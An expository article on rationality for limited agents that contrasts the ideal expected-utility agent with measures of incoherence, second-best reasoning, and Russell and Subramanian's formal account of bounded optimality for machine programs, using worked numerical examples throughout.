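# Bounded optimality and resource-rationality as replacements for similarity to an ideal agent

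## Ideal agents, limited agents and the problem of similarity

Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis are two approaches to rationality for agents with limited time, memory and computing power. The first developed in artificial intelligence and the second in cognitive science. Researchers in both fields compare what an agent does with the best it could do within its limits. In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The older and still more familiar standard is the ideal agent, which has beliefs that obey the laws of probability, always maximises expected utility given those beliefs, and needs no time or effort to think.

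The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon opened the dispute between these standards in the 1950s. He wanted economists to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with behaviour that an organism could produce with the information and computing capacity it actually has, and he coined the term "bounded rationality" for this project. *Resource Rationality* (Icard 2023) points out that the term is ambiguous. Some researchers use it to mean that people are rational only up to a point, and they document how far people fall below the ideal. Others use it to mean a separate standard that takes the limits into account from the start.

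### The ideal agent

Expected utility is a weighted average. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with a probability p for each, and a utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of the prospect P is then

V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If one euro is worth one unit of utility, the bet's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0. The ideal agent prefers the first bet both to the second and to not betting. Utility need not be proportional to money, though. Someone who needs that €10 for the train home might give its loss a utility of −30. The first bet then has an expected utility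 of −5, so the ideal agent in that position declines it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this rule follows from three conditions on preferences. First, the agent must be able to rank any two prospects, and its rankings must be transitive (if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it also prefers P to R). Second, no prospect may be infinitely better than another. Third, mixing two prospects with the same other prospect, in the same proportion, must not change their order. If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function on which it always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The conditions concern only the pattern of preferences, so an agent can meet them without calculating expected utilities.

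The ideal agent's degrees of belief lie between 0 and 1 and are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Every logical truth gets 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the degree for "one or the other" is the sum of their degrees. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, takes an example of incoherence from Richard Pettigrew. Yasho is more confident that Sonya is a political activist and an accountant than that Sonya is an accountant. No assignment of probabilities allows this, since Sonya cannot be both without being an accountant. When new evidence arrives, the ideal agent conditionalises, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out. Its new degree of belief in a claim is its old degree of belief in that claim on the supposition that the evidence is true.

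Coherence requires an agent to give every logical truth a degree of belief of 1, so the agent can have no doubts about any theorem, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Leonard Savage, a statistician who was one of the theory's main developers, pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

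No physical agent fits this description, partly because it demands consistent beliefs, and checking consistency can take far too long. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined someone with just 140 separate beliefs, an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. A brute-force check goes through every combination of marking each belief true or false, and there are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.4 × 10⁴². (The encyclopedia describes this as a number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) A machine that tested a billion billion combinations a second would need about three million times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods settle many cases quickly, but no known method is fast in every case. Human short-term memory, for comparison, holds about seven items and perhaps only four.

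Choosing the ideal action is no easier than forming ideal beliefs. Simon observed that a chess player using the textbook method of game theory would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), models of artificial agents have the same drawback because updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible courses of events to compare grows exponentially.

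The ideal also offers no guidance on whether to keep thinking, a decision that real agents face all day. An ideal agent never has to make this decision because its thinking takes no time or effort.

### Two uses of the ideal

People use the ideal agent for two purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One purpose of an ideal-agent model is to represent a real agent or predict what it will do. On Milton Friedman's account of economic method, an economist can model shoppers as maximisers if they behave as if they did the calculations, whether or not they actually do. Researchers treat AI systems in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) first assumes that a system maximises expected utility exactly, given its own model of the world, and then relaxes that assumption. Under the relaxed assumption, the system may fail to distinguish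 two options of nearly equal value, so it reliably rules out a decision only when some alternative is better by more than a fixed amount λ.

The other purpose of the ideal is to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the ideal in this role to the axioms of arithmetic, which determine which sums are right, though nobody offers them as an account of how children add or as a lesson plan.

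An ideal agent can be used to predict behaviour or as a standard for judging it, and the difference matters most when the agent departs from the ideal. If a chess player misses a forced win, a spectator who was using perfect play to predict the game had the wrong model, whereas a coach who was using it as the standard would conclude that the player made a mistake. Similarly, experiments in which people violate the axioms count against the ideal as a prediction but do not by themselves show that it is a bad standard. Models that are more psychological do not necessarily describe people better either. In *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, Moscati (2023) argues that the mechanisms in several of them are also too demanding for anyone to carry out, consciously or unconsciously.

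A judge, like a forecaster, has to decide in what respects the real agent is supposed to match the ideal one. Before anyone can call Yasho's beliefs incoherent, someone has to represent Yasho's state of mind as a set of numbers, and it is doubtful that Yasho's mind contains any. Roussos therefore treats the theory of coherent belief as a kind of modelling, in which philosophers use idealised representations for normative ends. Some of the idealisations, such as the transitivity of confidence, are norms. Others, such as degrees of belief exact to any decimal place, are arguably neither true of people nor required of them. A user of the model needs something like the key to a map to tell which is which.

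### Why "similar" settles so little

Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) makes the classic case against relying on similarity. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Goodman showed that counting shared properties fails too, because any two things share the same number. If a property is a class of things and the universe contains n things, a class that contains both a and b can include or exclude each of the other n − 2 things, so a and b share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

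In the argument, any class counts as a property, even the class containing only one suitcase and one glass of water. Most people would reject that one, but then somebody has to choose which properties matter and how much. Goodman replied that importance shifts with every change of context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares about the weight of the bags and the passenger cares about where they are going, so they will sort the same luggage differently.

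Specifying the respect in which an agent is similar to the ideal also makes the notion of similarity redundant. If two things are similar in having a certain property, they both have that property. For example, to claim that an agent resembles the ideal in having transitive preferences is to claim that it has transitive preferences. The choice of transitivity over some other feature still needs to be justified, and an appeal to resemblance does not justify it.

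Philosophers of science have also faced this problem, because scientific models are idealised and scientists still want to call some of them good. Ronald Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, accepts that anything is similar to anything else in countless respects, and lets the scientist choose which respects matter. He describes representation as a relation with four places: "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." James Watson claimed that his tin and cardboard model resembled DNA in structure, not in material, and its angles only had to be close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix. Similarly, someone studying diffusion can correctly model water as a collection of molecules, and someone studying flow through pipes can correctly model it as a continuous fluid.

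Michael Weisberg has tried to make the comparison itself exact, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) reviews. Weisberg starts from the contrast model that the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed. List the features of a and of b, give each set of features a weight f, and compute

similarity(a, b) = θ·f(features of both) − α·f(features of a only) − β·f(features of b only).

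This formula makes explicit what has to be chosen, namely the list of features, the weights and the three constants. Wendy Parker has objected that it handles near misses badly. Two reds of slightly different shade are alike without being the same feature. The same difficulty arises constantly in comparing agents. If the ideal agent's degree of belief is 0.70 and a person's is 0.69, someone has to set a tolerance to determine whether that counts as a shared feature or a difference.

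Giere's answer works well for prediction, because the purpose determines which respects of similarity matter and later observation shows whether the fit was close enough. It helps much less with judging an agent. The purpose then is to find out how well the agent reasons or acts, and the dispute is about which respects bear on that.

### One pair of agents, several rankings

Suppose Anna and Bruno are each about to leave the house, and the weather data in front of them support a 0.7 probability of rain. Carrying an umbrella reduces utility by 1 unit, and getting wet reduces it by 2. The ideal agent takes in the data immediately, expects to lose 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units without the umbrella, and carries it.

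Anna glances at the data, forms a degree of belief of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, and leaves the umbrella behind. Bruno studies the data for ten minutes and takes the umbrella, but his degrees of belief are 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, which add up to 1.1.

| Respect | Ideal agent | Anna | Bruno | Closer to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two degrees of belief | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Anna |
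| Degree of belief in rain | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Bruno |
| Choice | carries it | leaves it | carries it | Bruno |
| Time spent thinking | none | a second | ten minutes | Anna |

There is some reason to count each row. Bruno's incoherence is a defect because he would pay €0.70 for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and €0.40 for one worth €1 if it stays dry, and so would lose ten cents whatever the weather. Anna would avoid that sure loss, but she is badly wrong about the rain. Philosophers have devised numerical measures of distance from coherence, but these make only the first row more precise and don't settle how much weight it should get relative to the others.

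Adding up the agents' results instead of their similarities to the ideal agent gives a single ranking, provided that time spent is counted as a loss. If Bruno's ten minutes count as 0.6 units, his expected loss is 1.6 and Anna's is 1.4, so Anna ranks higher. If they count as 0.1, his expected loss is 1.1 and he ranks higher.

Two theorists who agree on all the mathematics can still face a choice about the respect in which to compare an agent with the ideal. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then notices that the menu also offers Lanzhou noodles, which the diner has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. An ideal agent would not let an option it is going to reject reverse its ranking of the other two. In a model that Aronowitz adapts from Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner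 has fixed, orderly preferences but gets only noisy readings of them, and the Lanzhou noodles are a clue to how good the Xi'an noodles are. Following earlier work by Icard, Aronowitz then builds a rival model with the same equations, in which the diner's preferences simply are the dispositions to produce those readings. In the first model the diner's preferences match the ideal agent's and only the access to them is poor, whereas in the second the preferences themselves change with the menu. Both models predict the same choices, so what the diner orders cannot show which model is correct.

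The first model places a limit inside the diner, between the preferences and the decision, and the diner counts as rational given that limit. The alternatives to the ideal agent rely on the same approach on a larger scale.

### From resemblance to limits

Roughly, an agent is boundedly optimal when no other program that its machine could run would score higher in the same task environment. This definition doesn't refer to the ideal agent, so we compare Anna with the best she could have done rather than with a being that reads data instantly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly proposes that software agents count as behaving correctly when their decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources they had.

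Whether Anna did the best she could depends on what we count as her limits. Icard is explicit that such verdicts are conditional on what it means for things to go well and on the agent's constraints. Suppose that spending ten minutes lowers Anna's utility by only 0.1. If a description of her limits includes a fixed habit of glancing at data, the glance may have been the best available to her. If it includes only her eyesight, her memory and the clock, she should have sat down and read. Simon had already allowed that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", which leaves room to count a habit as one of the limits.

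A standard that takes an agent's limits into account may remove the need for a similarity relation, or whoever describes the limits may have to make the same choices again about which features matter and how finely to measure them. Limits look like matters of fact, which supports the first view. A psychologist can measure a memory span, and an engineer can time a processor, before either has any view on whether the agent is rational. But a psychologist could measure Anna's habit just as well, which supports the second view.

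## The view that real agents should be judged by closeness to the ideal

No human being has fully coherent beliefs, but people can be more or less incoherent, and many philosophers think it is better to be less so. Lyle Zynda defended this view in 1996 by comparing a thinker to a machinist who has a drawing of a cylinder. No lathe turns a perfect cylinder, so no part matches the drawing exactly. The machinist still has to work to the drawing, because it determines which parts are better than others and gives the workshop a reason to buy a better lathe when one becomes available. Zynda argued that coherence is the same kind of standard for belief, even for people who will never achieve it.

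The comparison with cylinders depends on engineers being able to measure how far a part is out of round, and on rounder parts working better in the finished machine. A defender of closeness needs to show that the distance between actual and ideal beliefs can also be measured, and that closer beliefs are better. Staffel (2019) tries to do this in *Unsettled Thoughts*. Staffel's strategy, which Konek quotes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, is to look for the value that justifies a requirement of rationality, then for a way of having more or less of that value, and only then to choose a measure of distance on which approaching the ideal brings more of it.

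### Measuring incoherence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.6 in a claim A and 0.6 in its negation, not-A. Like Bruno, she is open to a sure loss. She would pay €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if A is true, and another €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if A is false. Only one ticket will pay out, so she would lose €0.20 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

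Clara's €0.20 loss depends on the size of the bets as well as on her beliefs. With €100 tickets, she would lose €20 on the same beliefs. To measure incoherence, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets and take the highest rate that any combination of bets can produce. They consider three ways of sizing a single bet: by its stake (here, what the ticket pays), by the most that the incoherent person could lose on it, or by the most that the opponent could lose. For several bets together, they either add up the sizes or take the largest. This gives six measures, and Clara gets a different number on each. Schervish and colleagues work out the first row of this table, and the others follow by the same method.

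| Size of a single bet | Sizes added up | Largest size only |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most that Clara could lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Most that her opponent could lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Other measures use the distance to the nearest coherent credences instead of bets. For Clara these are 0.5 and 0.5. The distance can be the sum of the differences, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, or the sum of their squares, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

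The variety of measures matters because, as Staffel shows, distance measures can give incompatible rankings, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit always put temperatures in the same order. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.6 in each of A, not-A, B and not-B, where B is a second claim unrelated to A. Dmitri has 0.65 in each of A and not-A, but a coherent 0.5 in each of B and not-B.

| Measure of incoherence | Clara | Dmitri | Closer to coherence |
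|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss ÷ sum of stakes | 0.10 | 0.15 | Clara |
| Sure loss ÷ largest stake | 0.40 | 0.30 | Dmitri |
| Sum of differences from nearest coherent credences | 0.40 | 0.30 | Dmitri |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.04 | 0.045 | Clara |

On the first measure, Clara's second confusion does not worsen her score. Bets on B and not-B add to her loss and to the total staked in the same proportion, so the rate stays at 0.10. In general, the worst fault alone determines the score. The measures differ over whether one large fault is worse than several small ones. Choosing between them is the same problem as choosing weights for similarity, and stating it exactly does not make the choice easier. Staffel's strategy does offer a way to choose, by asking what an agent gains from getting closer to the ideal.

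### What an agent gains by getting closer

The main gain is accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is better. If A is true, Clara's credences in A and not-A score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and the score is still 0.52.

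Suppose she lowers both credences to 0.55 without learning anything about A. She becomes more accurate, since her score drops to 0.505 whether or not A is true, and her sure loss on €1 tickets halves to €0.10. If she lowers both credences to 0.5, her score drops to 0.50 and the sure loss disappears.

A diagram with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-A on the vertical axis shows why this works. Perfectly accurate credences are at the corner (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these corners. Clara's Brier score is the squared distance from her point to the corner that matches the truth about A. If she moves towards the line at a right angle, she gets closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, her score of 0.52 is the sum of 0.02, the squared distance from her point to the line, and 0.50, the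 squared distance from the point where she reaches the line to either corner.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved in 2017 that this holds for many measures of inaccuracy besides the Brier score, and for more than a single pair of claims. Their proof covers measures that add up the errors on separate claims and are continuous, convex and strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with a coherent credence of, say, 0.7 expects 0.7 to score better than any other number. On every such measure, a step along the direct path to the nearest coherent credences makes an agent both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. In 2018 they showed that at least one way of approaching coherence improves accuracy and reduces Dutch-book losses at the same time. An agent that can't become fully coherent therefore still has a reason to become less incoherent.

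If the measure of distance comes from the measure of inaccuracy, as squared distance comes from the Brier score, an agent's distance from coherence equals the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy that was available to it. For Clara's beliefs about A, both are 0.02. Every comparison of distances therefore has a meaning, even between agents on different paths. But it takes a further argument to show that the agent who misses out on less guaranteed accuracy is the better believer.

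### Moves that carry no guarantee

Clara could also become coherent by adopting credences of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in not-A. Nobody could then make a Dutch book against her on A, and she would score zero for incoherence on every measure above. Her Brier score would be 0.02 if A is true but 1.62 if A is false, about three times as bad as her original score. The only coherent credences certain to score better than 0.6 and 0.6 are those that put A between about 0.49 and 0.51. Any others could improve or worsen her score, depending on whether A is true, so whether she should adopt them depends on her evidence.

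Konek discusses a case in which the evidence favours moving towards coherent credences other than the nearest ones. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and going halfway there would give him 0.35 and 0.35. Going halfway towards the known chances, 0.2 and 0.8, would give him 0.2 and 0.5. The two halfway positions are equally far from coherence on all four measures in the second table. However, given the chances, his expected Brier score falls from 0.68 to 0.545 in the first position and to 0.41 in the second.

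The direct path can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua has to choose between a bet that pays 3 units of utility on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the true chances, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6, and the second is better whenever the probability of heads is below one third. Joshua would choose the second bet if he used his credence in heads, and the first if he used his credence in tails. After he moves both credences to 0.5, he is coherent, but using either one he would choose the first bet, which is worth 0.8 units less.

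Konek concludes that vulnerability to a Dutch book is a sure sign of a fault, but that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, so neither faces a sure loss. Konek would keep Staffel's strategy but replace the sure loss with the average utility that an agent loses over the decisions it might face. If the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some step towards coherence then improves both. But if accuracy is measured by the spherical score and guidance by the logarithmic score, two well-known rivals of the Brier score, no step towards coherence guarantees both gains for an agent with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in a claim and its negation.

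Joshua's case doesn't refute Staffel, who acknowledges that the theory evaluates credences and cannot be used to work out how a particular irrational thinker should revise them. But it does show a limit of the evaluation, since someone who knows only how far Joshua is from coherence cannot tell which of the two halfway positions he has reached, though one is much better than the other.

Learning raises a further problem, because conditionalising, the ideal agent's rule for new evidence, can break down when the starting credences are incoherent. Suppose Yasho has a credence of 0.3 that Sonya is an activist and an accountant, but only 0.2 that she is an accountant. If Yasho then learns that she is an accountant, the rule divides the first number by the second and gives a credence of 1.5 that she is an activist, but credences can't exceed 1. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel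 2021) extends one of the main arguments for conditionalising to find a property that updating plans should have even when the starting credences are incoherent. Babic argues that updating can leave an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on which data arrive, and that comparisons between such agents therefore depend too much on luck.

### The theory of the second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a more general version of the difficulty in their theory of the second best. They showed that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best course.

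In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) separates several meanings of "approximating an ideal". An agent might get its variables as near as possible to their ideal values, get as much value as possible, copy as many features of the ideal as it can, or preserve the relationships that hold in the ideal. Copying features can clearly go wrong. If the ideal party has a hundred guests and cake for a hundred, but nobody comes, there is no point in baking the cake. The theory of the second best is interesting because it shows that preserving relationships can go wrong too, even though it seems safer because one piece of cake per guest correctly implies no cake for no guests.

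Daoust illustrates the theory with amounts a, b and c of apples, bananas and cherries, and a welfare of

F = ab + bc + ca,

subject to a limit on what is available,

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

The best allocation is about 0.577 apples, 0.668 bananas and 0.668 cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. It satisfies two conditions. The first is (b + c)/(a + b) = 1/(2b²c + 0.5c), and the second is equivalent to having equal amounts of bananas and cherries. Now suppose a constraint prevents the first condition from being met by forcing its left side to equal twice its right side. The highest possible welfare is then 1.108, with 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries. Someone who insisted on equal amounts because the ideal has them would get only about 1.097.

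The loss is small here, but it shows that satisfying one more of the ideal's conditions can leave an agent worse off. This happens when the best choice for one variable depends on the others. For example, fuel is worth more to someone with a car, and a second car is worth more to someone whose first has broken down.

Beliefs can interact in the same way. Bruno's credence of 0.7 in rain matched his evidence, but his 0.4 in dry weather was 0.1 too high. Suppose he cannot change the 0.4. He could become coherent by lowering his credence in rain to 0.6, but his expected Brier score, calculated with the probabilities his evidence supports, would rise from 0.43 to 0.44. Lower scores mean greater accuracy, so he does slightly better to keep the 0.7 and remain incoherent.

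Staffel's strategy includes a reply to this objection, since it does not depend on closeness being valuable in itself. The theorist chooses the measure of distance last, so that moving closer to the ideal brings more of the value that justifies the ideal. De Bona and Staffel's theorem shows that such a measure exists for coherence and accuracy, so accuracy never falls along the direct path to the optimum.

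The reply works for an agent that can move all its credences together and whose only goal is accuracy. If Clara's credence in not-A is stuck at 0.6, she can't take the direct path, and she can become coherent only by lowering her credence in A to 0.4. She would then score 0.72 if A is true, much worse than her original 0.52. The reply also depends on there being a single source of value. According to Daoust, Staffel grants that second-best problems can arise if the ideals of rational belief have several sources that sometimes conflict. Coherence and fit with the evidence conflict for Bruno, and an agent that must also count the time it spends thinking has a third consideration to weigh.

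### Whether limits change what rationality requires

So far the dispute has been about how to measure an agent's distance from the ideal, and when reducing it helps. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, objects that the standard itself leaves out the agent's limits. Philosophers agree that limits matter when judging actions. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London, even for someone who could, because the train saves so much time and energy. Thorstad argues that the same is true of thinking. We cannot have a duty to do reasoning that is beyond us, and it may be irrational to do a long calculation, even if we could manage it, when it takes time away from something more important.

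This argument has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of assessment, and a full account of human thinking needs the bounded kind. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on the thinker's limits, just as there is only one kind of rational action, which depends on what the agent's body can do. Thorstad favours the strong reading.

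The argument shifts attention from beliefs to the processes that produce them. Suppose Clara arrived at 0.6 and 0.6 by the best procedure available to her, and could have avoided the incoherence only by wasting a week on it. One could conclude that her beliefs are rational because the procedure was, so she is not required to be coherent at all. Or one could conclude that her beliefs are faulty even though the thinking behind them was not. One could then still use a measure of incoherence to grade her beliefs, but a poor grade would be no reason to criticise how she thinks.

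Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the ideal with an account of the word "ought". On this account, a person ought to do whatever they do in the highest-ranked possibilities consistent with the circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the second holds more fixed. Carr argues that ideal and bounded standards of belief likewise share one ranking, but only the bounded standard holds some of our mental limitations fixed. If so, Clara ought to be coherent and also, given her limits, ought to settle for less, which goes against Thorstad's strong reading.

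Carr also doubts that inability always excuses a failure to be rational. People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and they keep believing this even when shown proof that it is false. In a sense they cannot believe otherwise, yet they are a clear example of irrationality.

This is a defence of the ideal agent as a standard, but not of judging people by their closeness to it. Carr allows that moving closer to the ideal may not always be better. On this account, a limited agent ought to take the highest-ranked option possible within its limits, which need not be the one that most resembles the ideal. Thorstad could accept that, so the remaining dispute is over whether there is a correct way to decide which limits to hold fixed.

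Carr argues that wherever theorists of bounded rationality draw the line between the mental limitations they make allowances for and those they don't, they could have drawn it elsewhere. They make allowances for slow processing and limited storage, but not for implicit bias, unreliable shortcuts or overestimating one's own driving ability, although these are also limitations of human minds. Carr adds that the standards for limited thinkers are partly conventional, because a society could have adopted different rules of thumb for belief that served it equally well. The ideal avoids both problems because it holds no mental limitations fixed.

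Thorstad answers the charge of convention by arguing that a theory of bounded rationality can rank ways of thinking by the accuracy or other value they produce, whatever a society has agreed on. Thorstad draws the line by holding fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, which a review that Thorstad quotes defines as the aspects of the agent that stay constant over time and across different kinds of task. Processing speed and working memory capacity are part of the architecture, but an unreliable shortcut isn't, because the same mind could use a better procedure. An inflated opinion of one's driving is a product of such shortcuts. Thorstad doesn't claim that the line is perfectly sharp, and notes that philosophers accept a distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance without agreeing on exactly where it falls.

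By this test, Anna's habit of only glancing at the weather data is not one of her limits, since her mind is able to read them properly. The quoted definition is less clear about her, because if she has glanced at everything all her life, the habit is as constant over time and across tasks as her memory span. To exclude the habit from her limits, Thorstad has to rely on the claim that she could have done otherwise with the same architecture, which already assumes that the habit is not part of that architecture.

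## The view that the standard is the best program for the machine

It is hard to say whether Anna's habit of glancing at the data belongs to her architecture, partly because nobody designed her. An engineer building a chess computer seldom has this trouble, because the processor and memory are already fixed and the program is still to be written. Computer scientists who study bounded optimality start from this division between machine and program. They look for the program that would get the best results on the machine and propose it, instead of the ideal agent, as the standard.

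### From the cost of thinking to the choice of a program

Savage wondered in 1967 whether expected utility theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which means obeying the theory regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after taking that time and effort into account.

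In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz applied Good's idea to computer systems that advise doctors. He divided the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the patient and the drawbacks of getting that knowledge, which are mostly the harm caused by delay.

In Horvitz's main example, an automated system in an intensive-care unit has to estimate the probability that a patient with fast-changing breathing problems has a certain condition, because the treatment is costly. It can estimate the probability by random sampling, which keeps getting more precise for a long time. Or it can leave the less important connections out of its medical model, which gives a rough answer sooner but improves slowly after that. Horvitz draws curves for the two methods without numbers, but invented numbers show how the better choice depends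 on urgency. Suppose sampling gives an answer worth 90 units after ten minutes, and the simplified model gives one worth 60 units after two. If an answer loses 2% of its value with each minute of delay, sampling yields 90 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 74 units and the simplified model 60 × 0.98² ≈ 58. If the patient then runs short of oxygen and the loss rises to 20% a minute, sampling yields about 10 units and the simplified model about 38. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule may be worth more than any answer the system could compute.

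Horvitz used "bounded optimality" to mean getting the most utility out of computation, given the problems a system can expect and its resources. He doubted that the notion is always well defined. A system that chooses between strategies spends time on choosing, and may need another computation to decide how much time to spend on that, and so on. Its best choice may depend on how many of these levels it uses. Confirming that a choice is best also takes time, which makes the result less valuable. Horvitz therefore expected designers to do much of the checking in advance, and suggested comparing whole agents by their average utility over the problems they are likely to meet.

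In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined an agent as boundedly optimal if its program is the solution to the optimisation problem that its machine presents. They proposed redefining all of AI as the design of such agents, according to Furcy's (1999) summary of the first chapter. Russell and Subramanian gave a full mathematical treatment in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

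### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer might want an agent to have. Outside trivial environments, only the ideal agent has perfect rationality, because real agents need time to think.

An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually reaches the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would have this property, but, as Russell and Subramanian put it, may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move. At that rate, if the rules allowed three minutes for the move, the program would need about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years.

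If only the choice of moves counts, this program matches the ideal player perfectly. But it would lose every game on time, even to an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Someone who wanted to keep resemblance as the standard could count speed as well. They would then have to decide how to weigh speed against accuracy, and the obvious way to do that is to see which balance wins more games.

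The example applies to AI research as well as to how people judge agents. Russell and Subramanian describe a tradition in which researchers first design a calculatively rational program, then add shortcuts and approximations to get as close as possible to perfect rationality. They suspect, but admit they have not proved, that such programs are often poor starting points. If they are right, closeness to the ideal can mislead a designer much as it misled Joshua when he moved his credences to the nearest coherent pair.

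Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's type II rationality. Before each move, a chess program with this property runs the series of computations that leads to the best move it could find within the time limit. But choosing that series is often harder than the original chess problem. The definition ignores the time this choice takes, just as perfect rationality ignores the time it takes to choose a move.

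Approximations to metalevel rationality are still useful. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, describes a method that does the computations expected to improve the final decision fastest. In chess, for example, working out how to win after a stupid reply is of little use, because the opponent probably won't make one. Russell reports very good results from controlling game search this way, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that the known approximations are optimal in any sense.

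Bounded optimality, the fourth property, depends on the program's score, which reflects everything the program does, including any time it spends deciding what to think about. This addresses Horvitz's worry about endless levels of reasoning, because a program that goes through too many levels scores lower than one that goes through fewer. Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide for an agent built to make one decision in one situation, but they can differ for an agent that will face many situations, because there may be no single program that produces the best deliberation in each of them.

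### The formal definition

Russell and Subramanian build their definition from the outside in, beginning with what an agent does. Time runs in steps, and at each step the agent receives one percept from a set O and takes one action from a set A. The agent function f gives the action for every possible history of percepts,

f : Oᵗ → A,

where Oᵗ is the set of histories up to time t. The action may be a null action, which is what an agent takes while it is still thinking. An agent function therefore includes when the agent acts as well as what it does. The slow chess program and the ideal player would pick the same moves, but they have very different agent functions, because the slow program produces null actions long after its clock has run out.

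An environment E consists of a starting state, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. Once we know E and f, we know the whole history of states that will follow. A utility function U gives this history a score, so the value of f in E is

V(f, E) = U(the history that f produces in E).

If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities, and E stands for the whole set of them. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to represent it.

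Nothing so far has concerned computation. A machine M is a fixed interpreter that runs a program l one time step after another. At each step it combines the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept to produce a new internal state and an action:

M : (program, internal state, percept) → (new internal state, action).

The machine can execute only a finite number of instructions in a step, so during a long calculation it may produce nothing but null actions. Running l on M gives rise to one agent function, Agent(l, M). If L(M) is the finite set of programs that M can run, the agent functions it can produce are

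Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L(M) }.

Feasibility is a much stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible only if some program on this machine gives that output at the right time.

Limited memory alone rules out most agent functions, however fast the machine is. An agent that receives one of two percepts and takes one of two actions at each of ten steps can have 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 histories, counting partial ones. An agent function specifies one of two actions for each history, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ agent functions. A machine with 100 bytes for its program can hold at most 2⁸⁰⁰ different programs, so it can implement at most one in 2¹²⁴⁶ of these functions.

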